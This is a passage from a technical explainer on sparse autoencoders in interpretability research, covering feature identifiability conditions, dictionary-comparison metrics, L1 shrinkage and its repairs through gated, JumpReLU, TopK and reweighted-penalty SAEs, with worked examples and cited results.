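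The proof averages the activations of all inputs that contain feature $i$. Feature $i$ contributes its average strength, which is substantial. Every other feature contributes at most $\rho_2$, because it is present on at most that share of these inputs and no strength exceeds 1. The average therefore points roughly along $v_i$. The proof requires only that this average exists, not that anyone knows in advance which inputs to average. A rival factorisation must give the same average, so some combination of its directions must reproduce $v_i$. Chen and colleagues then show that different features need separate groups of rival directions.

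### The co-occurrence threshold

A rough calculation gives the same threshold. The squared lengths of nearly perpendicular contributions approximately add, so $n$ contributions of size $\rho_2$ have a combined length of about $\rho_2\sqrt{n}$, which is small if $\rho_2$ is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

For 256 features, the threshold is $1/16$, or 0.0625. If a feature is present on 1,000 inputs, any other feature should be present on far fewer than 63 of them. When each input has three features chosen at random, any other given feature appears on about $2/255$, or 0.8%, of a feature's inputs, which is well below the threshold.

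The rough calculation above is pessimistic. With three features per input, each feature shares an input with only two others, so at most 32 partners can reach a rate of 0.0625. If all strengths are equal, their combined contribution is about 35% as long as the feature's own, whereas the rough calculation would make the two equally long, so the condition may be stricter than identifiability requires.

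Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on artificial data with 256 random directions in 48 dimensions and three features per input. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents, using a simple form of their method, which adjusts how often each latent activates. The share of features that the SAEs recovered fell sharply as $\rho_2$ approached the threshold of 0.0625. Below the threshold, the distribution of similarities between latents and their closest features had a clear peak that indicated successful learning, but this peak was absent at the threshold.

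A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.946 with it. Chen and colleagues derive this threshold from a third of the smallest angle between any two features, which ensures that one latent can't count as recovering two features. The closest two features were therefore only about 57 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.55, so the near-orthogonality condition was met only rather loosely.

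The collapse is good evidence that frequent co-occurrence makes this training method fail on this kind of data. It is weaker evidence about whether the features are identifiable, because the theorem guarantees recovery below the threshold but does not prove that recovery fails above it.

### Concepts that nest or travel together

Real concepts probably violate the co-occurrence condition very often. Suppose a model has one feature for computer code and another for Python. Every Python text is code, so $\rho_2$ is 1, however many features there are. Most code isn't Python, but that doesn't lower $\rho_2$, which is the larger of the two shares. Paris and the Eiffel Tower don't nest this way, but they also appear together far more often than they would by chance.

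A common feature can exceed the co-occurrence threshold even if it is independent of every other feature. If it is present on 10% of all inputs, it is also present on 10% of the inputs that contain any other given feature, which is already above the threshold for 256 features. The threshold falls as the number of features rises, to about 0.4% for 65,536 features and 0.1% for a million.

When features are nested, a wrong dictionary can give a sparser reconstruction than the true one. Suppose code and Python have perpendicular directions $c$ and $p$, and both are present at strength 1 in every Python text. The true dictionary reconstructs such a text's activation with two active latents and an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with the directions $c$ and $(c+p)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it just as perfectly with one active latent and an L1 penalty of 1.41. But this dictionary's "code" latent is inactive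 on Python texts, so anyone who used it to find code would miss all of them.

This problem is called absorption because the specific latent absorbs the general feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) summarises earlier work in which latents failed to activate on inputs that plainly contained their concept. It attributes these failures to the sparsity objective, which causes them whenever features form a hierarchy, and reports that changing the SAE's size or sparsity doesn't fix them.

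Chen and colleagues' theorem requires the dictionary's directions to be nearly orthogonal. This rules out the absorbed dictionary as an alternative, because its two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Ordinary SAE training does not have this requirement.

### The spark condition

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) relies on a different theorem, which restricts the dictionary but not how often features occur together. A list of feature strengths is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of them are nonzero. The dictionary must satisfy the spark condition, which means that two different $k$-sparse lists never produce the same activation. Equivalently, any $2k$ of its directions are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This requires $2k \le d$, because a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ linearly independent directions. Within that limit the condition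 is easy to meet. For example, 16 random directions in 8 dimensions satisfy it for $k = 3$ with probability one.

The spark condition by itself only ensures that the strengths are unique once the dictionary is known, and finding the dictionary as well is harder. In the toy example with the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.6,-0.8)$, up to two features are active at a time, so the spark condition fails because $2k = 4$ exceeds $d = 2$. Each activation still has only one decomposition if the directions are known, because strengths can't be negative. But the sparsity limit gives almost no information about which directions are the true ones, since any three directions that surround the origin can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly with at most two latents active.

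With enough of the right data, though, the spark condition does determine an unknown dictionary, as Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved. They construct

$$N = k \binom{n}{k}^2$$

Suppose that a dictionary satisfying the spark condition turns these $k$-sparse lists of strengths for $n$ features into activations. Then any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the activations exactly, with at most $k$ active latents each, must be the same up to order and scale. The scale factors can be negative because the theorem allows negative strengths.

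For 16 features with 3 active, there are 560 possible combinations of active features, so $N = 3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ activations. Each combination gets 1,680 of them. A rival dictionary also has 560 combinations, so at least three of the 1,680 activations must use the same rival combination. These three activations are linearly independent, so they determine a three-dimensional subspace that both the true and rival combinations must span. Comparing subspaces then isolates each feature's direction. For example, feature 1 has the only direction that lies both in the subspace of features 1, 2 and 3 and in that of features 1, 4 and 5.

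The 940,800 activations are sufficient but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer show that if the strengths are random, four activations per combination, or 2,240 in total, determine the dictionary with probability one. If the combinations are also random, some will come up less often than others, but 44,800 activations are enough with a probability of at least 95%. These results are consistent with a test by Song and colleagues, in which a TopK SAE recovered 16 directions almost perfectly from only 50,000 activations.

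Even the smaller numbers of activations are impractical at the scale of a language model. With 16,384 features and three active at a time, four per combination would require 2.9 trillion activations. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction and exactly as many latents as features. Real SAEs always leave some error, and nobody knows how many features a language model has.

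### A unique solution and a way to find it

Even if all the conditions hold and only one dictionary fits the data, training may not find it. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee applies to any sparse method that succeeds in reconstructing the data, but training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, so it may settle on a dictionary that neither reconstructs the data exactly nor matches the true features.

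Song and colleagues argue that TopK training brings an SAE closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because TopK fixes the number of active latents and training lowers the reconstruction error. They add a "round-trip property", meaning that if the decoder turns a $k$-sparse list into an activation, the encoder turns that activation back into the same list. This implies the spark condition, because the encoder returns only one list for each activation, so two different $k$-sparse lists can't produce the same activation.

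However, the round-trip property can't hold exactly in an SAE with more latents than dimensions if two or more latents can be active at once. To return the right strength whatever else is active, a latent needs an encoder direction perpendicular to every other latent's decoder direction, and at most $d$ latents in $d$ dimensions can meet this requirement. The toy SAE with tied weights failed in this way. A trained SAE may well come close to the property on the combinations of latents that occur in practice, but then the theorem offers a plausible explanation of why TopK SAEs might agree with each other and doesn't guarantee that they will.

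Besides the identifiability theorem, Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their training method finds every feature. They believe this is the first such proof for an SAE. The proof needs further assumptions, including random feature directions, features that are about equally common, and a very wide SAE whose latents don't influence one another during training.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the features violate the conditions for recovery. Making the SAE wider only adds candidate directions.

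### Comparing dictionaries when the truth is unknown

The true feature directions in a language model are unknown, so researchers usually train the same SAE with several random seeds and compare the resulting dictionaries. If the data determine the features and training finds them, the dictionaries should agree. But agreement doesn't prove that the SAEs found the true features, because two SAEs that both absorb a code feature into a Python latent would also agree.

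The simplest measure is maximum cosine similarity, as in Conjecture's tests, but with the latents of one run in place of the true features. Chen and colleagues turn this into a percentage by counting the latents whose similarity exceeds a threshold in all the other runs. They count only the latents with the strongest or most selective activations, because many latents rarely activate.

Matching latents by maximum cosine similarity can pair several of them with the same partner. If one run has two latents for Arabic and the other has only one, both of the first run's latents may count as matched, even though the second run has nothing that corresponds to the extra one. One-to-one matching prevents this by giving each latent a different partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

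Song and colleagues average the similarities of these pairs to get the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $M$ latents each,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M} \max_{\sigma} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left| \cos\big(u_m, u'_{\sigma(m)}\big) \right| ,$$

where $u_m$ and $u'_m$ are the decoder directions and $\sigma$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. If the true dictionary is known, the same formula can compare a learned dictionary with it, and the result is then called GT-MCC, for "ground truth".

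Two properties of the PW-MCC inflate it. It uses absolute cosine similarity, so opposite directions count as a perfect match, even though they would usually mean different things. Unrelated dictionaries also score above zero. In 8 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.29, and matching the more similar pairs raises the score further. This second effect matters much less in the hundreds of dimensions of a language model, where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

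Instead of an average, researchers can report the share of latents whose similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7. Chen and colleagues vary the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 accepts directions up to 46 degrees apart. Two directions in a large space are very unlikely to be that close by chance, but this is still a generous definition of "the same feature". The absorbed Python latent in the example above has a similarity of 0.71 with the true code direction, so it would count as a match.

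Some evidence suggests that latents with similar directions also have similar meanings. Song and colleagues matched the latents of two SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160M and automatically generated a description of each latent. A language model then rated the similarity of the paired descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. The upper group is too broad to show whether the descriptions already agree at 0.7.

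An average and a thresholded share can also rank the same dictionaries differently. Suppose two training methods each produce an SAE with four latents, and a second run of each method gives the following matched similarities:

| Method | Matched similarities | Average | Share of at least 0.7 | Share of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% | 75% |
| B | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.72 | 100% | 0% |

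Method A has the higher average, but method B has the larger share of directions above 0.7. If the threshold is raised to 0.8, method A has the larger share. Method A reproduced three directions closely and failed to reproduce the fourth, while method B reproduced all four only roughly. Method A is probably better for someone who wants to reuse a latent's interpretation from one run to the next.

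## How the L1 penalty shrinks activations, and how this was repaired

An SAE can learn exactly the right feature directions and still underestimate how strongly those features are active. The L1 penalty causes this error, called shrinkage, even with one feature, one latent and no noise.

### One latent

Let $x$ be the feature's true strength and $z$ the latent's activation. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12 (x - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \ge 0.$$

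The derivative with respect to $z$ is $z - x + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = x - \lambda$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda$, this value is negative, and the best allowed choice is zero. So

$$z = \max(x - \lambda,\ 0).$$

The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount, $\lambda$, from every activation, stopping at zero, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a strength of 1.0 becomes 0.8, a strength of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and a strength of 0.15 becomes 0. A ReLU encoder can do this subtraction exactly, with a bias of $-\lambda$.

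The amount of shrinkage depends on how one writes the loss. Without the factor ½ on the squared error, it is $\lambda/2$. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use that version in an example where $\lambda = 1$ and the SAE reconstructs a strength of 1 as ½. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) average the squared error over the $d$ dimensions of the activation, which raises the amount to $\lambda d/2$. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M had $\lambda = 0.002$ and $d = 512$, so by this calculation each activation would lose 0.512. Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

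The same effect occurs in the lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. The lasso selects a few variables but underestimates the size of their coefficients. Statisticians often correct this by refitting the selected variables without the penalty, and the first repair for SAEs followed the same idea.

### Several active latents

Real activations contain several features at once. Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be the decoder directions of the latents that are active on some input. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

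$$z = a - \lambda G^{-1} \mathbf{1}.$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations that would minimise the squared error alone, $G = U^T U$ contains the dot products of the active directions, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. If the directions are perpendicular, $G$ is the identity matrix and each activation shrinks by $\lambda$, as before.

For two latents whose directions have cosine similarity $c$, the L1 penalty lowers each activation by $\lambda/(1+c)$. In the two-dimensional toy example, features 1 and 3 had strengths 4 and 5 and a cosine similarity of $-0.6$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, each activation falls by 0.5, to 3.5 and 4.5. If the cosine similarity were $+0.6$, each would fall by only 0.125. Activations shrink more when their directions oppose each other because the directions partly cancel, so lowering both activations reduces the penalty while changing the reconstruction very little.

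With three latents, the penalty can raise an individual activation. Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions and the third has a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to both. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty lowers the activations of the perpendicular pair by 0.29 each and raises the third activation by 0.14. The total activation always falls, but the penalty also moves activity towards directions that lie between others.

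These formulas give the best activations for each input separately. An SAE's encoder has to produce them with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so a trained SAE's activations match the formulas only roughly.

Some underestimation has causes other than the penalty. The toy SAE with tied weights recovered strengths of 1 and 2.6 instead of 4 and 5, although its loss contained no penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example in which two interfering features have strengths 1.0 and 0.8 and the SAE recovers 0.2 and 0, which is what would remain if they pointed in opposite directions and cancelled. A third feature, which has a dimension to itself, keeps its full strength. Wright and Sharkey describe a related effect called regression dilution, where noise in the input of a regression lowers the fitted coefficient. Changing the sparsity penalty can't be expected to fix either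 problem.

### Why decoder lengths matter

The derivation assumes that each decoder vector has length one. Without this restriction, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by lengthening the decoder vectors and shrinking the activations in proportion.

One solution is to rescale the decoder vectors to length one throughout training. Another is to let the lengths vary and include them in the penalty:

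$$\lambda \sum_m z_m \lVert u_m \rVert .$$

Lengthening $u_m$ and reducing $z_m$ by the same factor now leaves the penalty unchanged. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a version of this penalty in a method for comparing the features of two language models, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They kept the L1 penalty to simplify the explanation, and noted that TopK and some other ways of enforcing sparsity perform better.

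Both solutions stop the SAE from evading the penalty, but neither reduces shrinkage.

### The incentive to merge features

The L1 penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. In the earlier example of code and Python, two perpendicular features that occur together at strength 1 incur a penalty of $2\lambda$ as separate latents but only $1.41\lambda$ as a single latent along the diagonal. When the loss includes the squared error and the activations shrink to the values that minimize it, the losses at $\lambda = 0.2$ are 0.36 for the separate latents and 0.26 for the merged one.

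Merging two features into one latent can lower the loss even when their strengths differ. With strengths of 1 and 0.5, the diagonal direction no longer fits exactly, but its loss is still slightly lower than that of separate latents, at 0.255 against 0.260. With strengths of 1 and 0.3, separate latents have the lower loss, at 0.22 against 0.29. So the incentive to merge is strongest for features whose strengths rise and fall together.

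This incentive also leads to absorption. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives an example in which a latent for "lion" also represents that the word starts with L, while the latent for words starting with L no longer responds to "lion".

A narrow SAE can also mix features because it has too few latents to represent them separately, and removing the L1 penalty wouldn't prevent this. In an SAE with one latent, no biases and no penalty, if feature 2 occurs on half of the inputs that contain feature 1 and nowhere else, the direction with the lowest squared error lies 32 degrees away from feature 1, towards feature 2. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies this kind of mixing in toy models and in SAEs trained on language models, and finds that it gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

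The L1 penalty can still be useful when the network represents something along one direction. A single latent aligned with that direction can reconstruct a component of strength $s$ with an activation of $s$, while latents at 60 degrees to it, whose sideways parts cancel, need a total activation of $2s$. L1 therefore favors the single latent, but TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it favors neither solution if both fit within its limit. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds an L1 term to TopK training on GPT-2, which also makes dictionaries from different random seeds more similar.

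### Measuring shrinkage

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage by asking how much one would have to rescale an SAE's reconstructions to minimise the squared error. They define the relative reconstruction bias as

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The best rescaling factor is $1/\gamma$. An unbiased SAE has $\gamma = 1$, and one that shrinks its reconstructions has $\gamma < 1$.

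Their results for L1 SAEs include the following runs, all with 196,608 latents on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a language model from Google:

| L0 | γ | Best rescaling | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 0.773 | +29% | 92.5% |
| 16.0 | 0.810 | +23% | 99.2% |
| 21.3 | 0.824 | +21% | 99.6% |
| 46.4 | 0.874 | +14% | 99.9% |
| 50.3 | 2.179 | −54% | 9.5% |

The first four rows fit the theory well, since a stronger penalty leaves fewer latents active and shrinks the reconstructions more. The last row doesn't fit, and there are other exceptions. In the runs at this layer where most latents had died, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.95 to 2.18. So $\gamma$ seems to measure shrinkage reliably only when most latents are alive.

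$\gamma$ also gives little weight to weak features. If strengths of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15 are equally common in the one-latent example, the latent's activations are 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.78. That is close to 0.8, the value for the strongest activation alone, even though the 0.3 has shrunk by two thirds and the 0.15 has fallen to zero.

A more direct test keeps the set of active latents on each input fixed and recalculates only their activations to minimise the squared error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* applies this test to an L1 SAE trained on a toy model with about four active latents per input. The activations rose by 22.5% on average, and the squared error fell by 91.2%. For a TopK SAE, the average activation fell by only 0.05%. This is good evidence that the L1 penalty causes the shrinkage, though correcting the activations should help most in a toy model like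 this one, where the features are cleanly defined.

### Correcting the strengths after training

Wright and Sharkey tried to repair L1 SAEs they had already trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, with 2,048 latents per layer. In the first five of the six layers, reconstructions were on average 84–89% as long as the original activations.

This overstates shrinkage somewhat, because an imperfect reconstruction should be shorter than its input even when it is unbiased. If an SAE with $\gamma = 1$ leaves 20% of the squared length of its inputs unexplained, its reconstructions are typically about 89% as long as the inputs. A fairer estimate comes from how much longer the reconstructions get when one removes the penalty.

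Wright and Sharkey therefore gave each latent an adjustable scale factor and trained again without the penalty. They kept the encoder frozen, so the same latents stayed active on each input. Adjusting both the scale factors and the decoder brought the reconstructions in those five layers up to 92–98% of the original length. It also reduced the squared error by 8.8% and closed 24% of the perplexity gap, which is how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activation. Adjusting only the scale factors and the decoder bias achieved about two thirds of each improvement. When they also trained the encoder, many more latents became active and the SAE lost much of its sparsity.

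Adding the missing constant back to each nonzero activation, as a commenter on the study suggested, would work if the active directions were always perpendicular. Otherwise, the right correction is $\lambda G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, which depends on which other latents are active. Neither a constant nor a scale factor can recover a feature that the penalty has reduced to zero.

The fine-tuned scale factors only partly matched the simple theory. As predicted, weak latents needed more rescaling, with a correlation of −0.71 between the scale factor and the logarithm of the latent's strength. But frequent latents also needed more rescaling, with a correlation of 0.79, although the theory predicts that frequency shouldn't matter. The effect remained after controlling for strength. The prediction may be wrong because it assumes that latents barely interfere with one another.

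Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test on a small one-layer language model. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of an L1 SAE and trained only a scale and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality between the L1 SAE and their method. Most of the gap must therefore come from the directions or from how the encoder decides which latents are active.

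### Gated SAEs

The encoder of an ordinary SAE both detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty helps detection by keeping most latents off, but it biases the strength estimates downward. A gated SAE separates detection from estimation and applies the penalty only to detection.

1. The gate computes a pre-activation $\pi_m$ for each latent. The latent is on if $\pi_m > 0$ and off otherwise.
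2. A separate magnitude path computes $\text{ReLU}(w'_m \cdot \bar{x} + b'_m)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the centred activation.
3. The latent's activation is the magnitude if the gate is on, and zero if it is off.

To save parameters, both paths use the same encoder direction for each latent and differ only in its length and in the bias.

Training the gate is harder than it looks, because switching between on and off is a step, and a step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this with the loss

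$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m \text{ReLU}(\pi_m) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}} \rVert^2 .$$

The middle term penalises the gate's positive pre-activations, which do have a gradient. On its own, it would push them all to zero. The last term prevents this by requiring them to give a good reconstruction $\hat{x}_{\text{gate}}$ when passed through the decoder. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so that the shrunken gate values don't distort the dictionary. Performance got worse when Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder in this term.

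In the one-latent example with $\lambda = 0.2$, feature strengths of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15 give gate pre-activations of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.05, the same shrinkage as before. The magnitude path has no penalty, so the gated SAE restores the first two activations to 1.0 and 0.3, although the second had lost two thirds of its strength. The weakest feature is still missed, with a final activation of 0, because its gate pre-activation is negative.

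Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on the one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Each training step of a gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation because the decoder runs twice, so they gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ close to 1 on the one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B. At many places in the models, a gated SAE needed about half as many active latents as an L1 SAE to preserve the language model's predictions equally well.

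It is less clear that gated SAEs learn better features. In a blinded study, people rated the interpretability of 342 latents from gated and L1 SAEs on a scale from 0 to 2. The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In another experiment, Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to find good activations for each dictionary. The best gated dictionary was then only slightly better than the best L1 dictionary, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from the encoder. L1 SAEs also tend to have many latents with very low activations, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that removing these might close some of the gap.

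Gated SAEs looked less reliable in a more recent test. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) trained them on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With roughly 120 active latents per input, 63% of the latents were dead at one site and 84% at another, even though training periodically reinitialized dead latents. At one site, raising $\lambda$ sometimes increased the number of active latents, and this happened in all three runs. However, these gated SAEs reused the decoder directions in the encoder, and the toy example showed that SAEs tied in this way can handle interfering features badly. The results may therefore be worse than the original design would give.

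Wieciech and colleagues also object that an SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs two of them to represent opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Their alternative uses a gate that opens in both directions, so each latent can be positive or negative. With half as many latents, its explained variance was within 0.025 of the gated SAE's at an L0 of 64, and its share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. But when raters examined the positive and negative sides of individual latents, they rarely found opposites they could name. The signed latents seem to use the dictionary more efficiently, but mostly by storing unrelated things on opposite sides of one direction.

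### JumpReLU SAEs

A gated SAE whose two paths share their directions is equivalent to an SAE with one encoder and the JumpReLU activation function. This function leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold $\theta$ and sets it to zero otherwise. In the one-latent example, $\theta$ is 0.2.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train such SAEs directly, with a separate threshold for each latent. They also give a second reason why an ordinary ReLU underestimates strengths. Interference often gives a latent a small positive pre-activation when its feature is absent. A ReLU can remove these false positives only by lowering the bias, which also reduces every correct activation. A threshold removes them without changing the values above it.

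The sparsity penalty changes too. Instead of the sum of the activations, it is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, so an active latent costs the same whatever its strength. For one latent, the loss is

$$\tfrac12 (x-z)^2 + \lambda\,[z > 0],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the latent is active and 0 otherwise. Leaving the latent off costs $x^2/2$ in reconstruction error, and turning it on costs $\lambda$. So it should be on when $x > \sqrt{2\lambda}$, with its full strength $z = x$. With $\lambda = 0.02$ the threshold is 0.2, and strengths of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15 become 1.0, 0.3 and 0.

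The difficulty is again the gradient. For almost any single input, moving the threshold slightly changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, however. Raising $\theta$ by a tiny amount switches off the inputs whose pre-activations lie just above it. Each of them adds $\theta^2/2$ to the error and saves $\lambda$, so the derivative of the average loss is

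$$p(\theta)\left(\frac{\theta^2}{2} - \lambda\right),$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. The derivative is zero at $\theta = \sqrt{2\lambda}$, which is the correct threshold.

To estimate this derivative from a batch of inputs during training, Rajamanoharan and colleagues count only the inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold, and divide by the window's width, called the bandwidth. A window that is too narrow contains too few inputs, which makes the estimate noisy, while one that is too wide includes inputs that a small change in the threshold wouldn't affect, which biases the estimate. They found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across models after they rescaled the activations to a standard size. If the pre-activations had a probability density of 1 at the threshold, about four inputs in a batch of 4,096 would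 fall inside that window, and a rarely active latent would have far fewer.

The sparsity penalty sends gradients only to the thresholds. The encoder and decoder directions are trained on reconstruction error alone, so the penalty no longer shrinks activations. A variant of the loss also lets researchers set a target L0, much as they set $K$ in TopK.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents each, at several places in Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, replacing the model's activations with JumpReLU reconstructions harmed its predictions less than using gated reconstructions, and no more than using TopK ones. JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents, even without reinitialization. They also took less compute to train than gated SAEs, because each training step runs the decoder only once. In 405 blinded ratings, people judged the latents of all three types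 about equally interpretable.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be hard to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of all latents (fewer than about 80), but they appear in a large share of any analysis because they are active so often.

The incentive to merge features also remains, at least in theory. Merging two perpendicular features of equal strength reduces the L1 penalty from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$. If the penalty is instead on the number of active latents, merging reduces it from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$, whatever the angle between the features. So JumpReLU repairs the activation strengths, but it gives no reason to expect separate latents for features that always occur together.

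Learned thresholds had become common by 2025. In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published a training recipe that uses them along with other techniques from *Jumping Ahead*. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to a widely used software library, describes JumpReLU as state of the art but says it may be trickier to train than a variant of TopK. Better reconstruction has not clearly made SAEs more useful, though. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites benchmark results in which no training method was definitively best on downstream tasks.

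### Dead latents and reweighted penalties

The L1 penalty can also kill latents. Activating a latent lowers the loss only if the dot product of its decoder direction with the unexplained part of the activation exceeds $\lambda$. Early in training, the directions are still close to random, and in 512 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given feature. The penalty then easily outweighs the improvement in reconstruction, so the latent's activation falls to zero and it stops receiving gradients. In the Transformer Circuits Thread in February 2024, Anthropic researchers described this as the penalty killing latents before they learn a useful direction.

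Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the problem goes deeper than bad luck at the start. They call it feature starvation and attribute it to overlapping directions. For two active latents with cosine similarity $c$, the difference between their best activations is

$$z_1 - z_2 = \frac{(u_1 - u_2)\cdot \bar{x}}{1 - c}.$$

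If the directions are perpendicular, a change of 0.1 in the numerator changes this difference by 0.1. At $c = 0.9$ it changes the difference by 1, and at $c = 0.99$ by 10, provided both latents remain active. The best activations can therefore change sharply when the input changes slightly, and a single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU can't reproduce these changes. Some latents end up dead, with negative pre-activations on every input.

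Chaudhry and colleagues also measured shrinkage in L1 SAEs on Pythia-70M, where activations lost up to about 25% of their magnitude when about 22 latents were active.

P-annealing keeps the penalty smooth but reduces shrinkage by making it flatter for strong activations. It replaces $z$ in the penalty with $z^p$ and gradually lowers $p$ from 1 towards 0. At $p = ½$, for example, the downward pull is $0.5\lambda$ on an activation of 1 and $2.5\lambda$ on an activation of 0.04. Strong features therefore shrink less, but p-annealing doesn't prevent latents from dying. *Aligned Training* (2026) tested it on Pythia-160M and found that only about 73% of latents stayed alive with p-annealing alone. Adding the paper's own method, which addresses misalignment between encoder and decoder directions, kept nearly all latents alive.

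The remedy that Chaudhry and colleagues propose, the adaptive elastic net, gives each latent its own penalty weight $w_m$ and adds a small squared penalty:

$$\tfrac12 \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_m w_m z_m + \lambda_2 \sum_m z_m^2 .$$

The weight depends on how the latent's average activation compares with a reference average, that of the most active latents. With the paper's settings, it is the square root of the ratio of the reference average to the latent's own average, kept between 0.01 and 10. A latent with four times the reference average has a weight of 0.5, and one with a hundredth of it has the maximum of 10. Well-established latents are so lightly weighted that they are almost free of the penalty and shrink less. Training starts with equal weights and introduces the differences gradually, so that new latents have a chance to become established. The squared penalty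 makes the optimal activations less sensitive to small changes in the input.

On Pythia-70M with 4,096 latents, about 32 of them active, 1.3% of latents were dead for the adaptive elastic net and 13.9% for TopK. With about 16 active latents, the adaptive elastic net had more dead latents than TopK, 6.6% against 2.3%. TopK explained more of the variance in both cases, for example 76% against 72% with about 32 active latents. With about 128 active latents, the adaptive elastic net still shrank activations more than TopK, scoring 0.876 against 0.954 on a measure where higher means less shrinkage.

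The differences were larger on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and about 128 of them active. The adaptive elastic net left 39% of latents dead, compared with 80% for TopK, but it explained only 47% of the variance, compared with 66% for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation failure alone can't explain why so many latents remained dead. They trained on about 400 million tokens, which may be too few to activate very specialised latents.

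The comparison also puts TopK at a disadvantage, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every SAE without the auxiliary techniques that normally revive dead latents. *Jumping Ahead* used such a technique for its TopK SAEs, which had few dead latents.

The explanation for why the adaptive elastic net works is not entirely convincing either. At one point, Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents to a heavier penalty on highly active ones, but their formula gives those latents the smallest weights. The squared penalty falls more heavily on strong activations, but it is tiny at their setting of $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$. For a pair of latents, it replaces $1 - c$ in the formula above with $1 - c + 0.0002$, which makes a real difference only if the directions are nearly identical. It may matter more when many overlapping latents are active together. Chaudhry and colleagues also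 leave human-centred tests of interpretability to future work, so they don't show whether the additional live latents represent anything a person would recognise.

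## How TopK selection works, and where chance enters

A TopK SAE avoids L1 shrinkage because it limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their activations. But each input trains only the latents that the SAE keeps, so a tiny difference in activation between two latents can determine which one is trained.

### One training step

1. Compute the pre-activations $y_m$ from the centred input $\bar{x}$, as in any SAE.
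2. Keep the $K$ largest and set the rest to zero. A ReLU usually ensures that no negative value gets through, though for reasonable choices of $K$ the largest values are almost always positive anyway.
3. Decode the remaining activations $z_m$ into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
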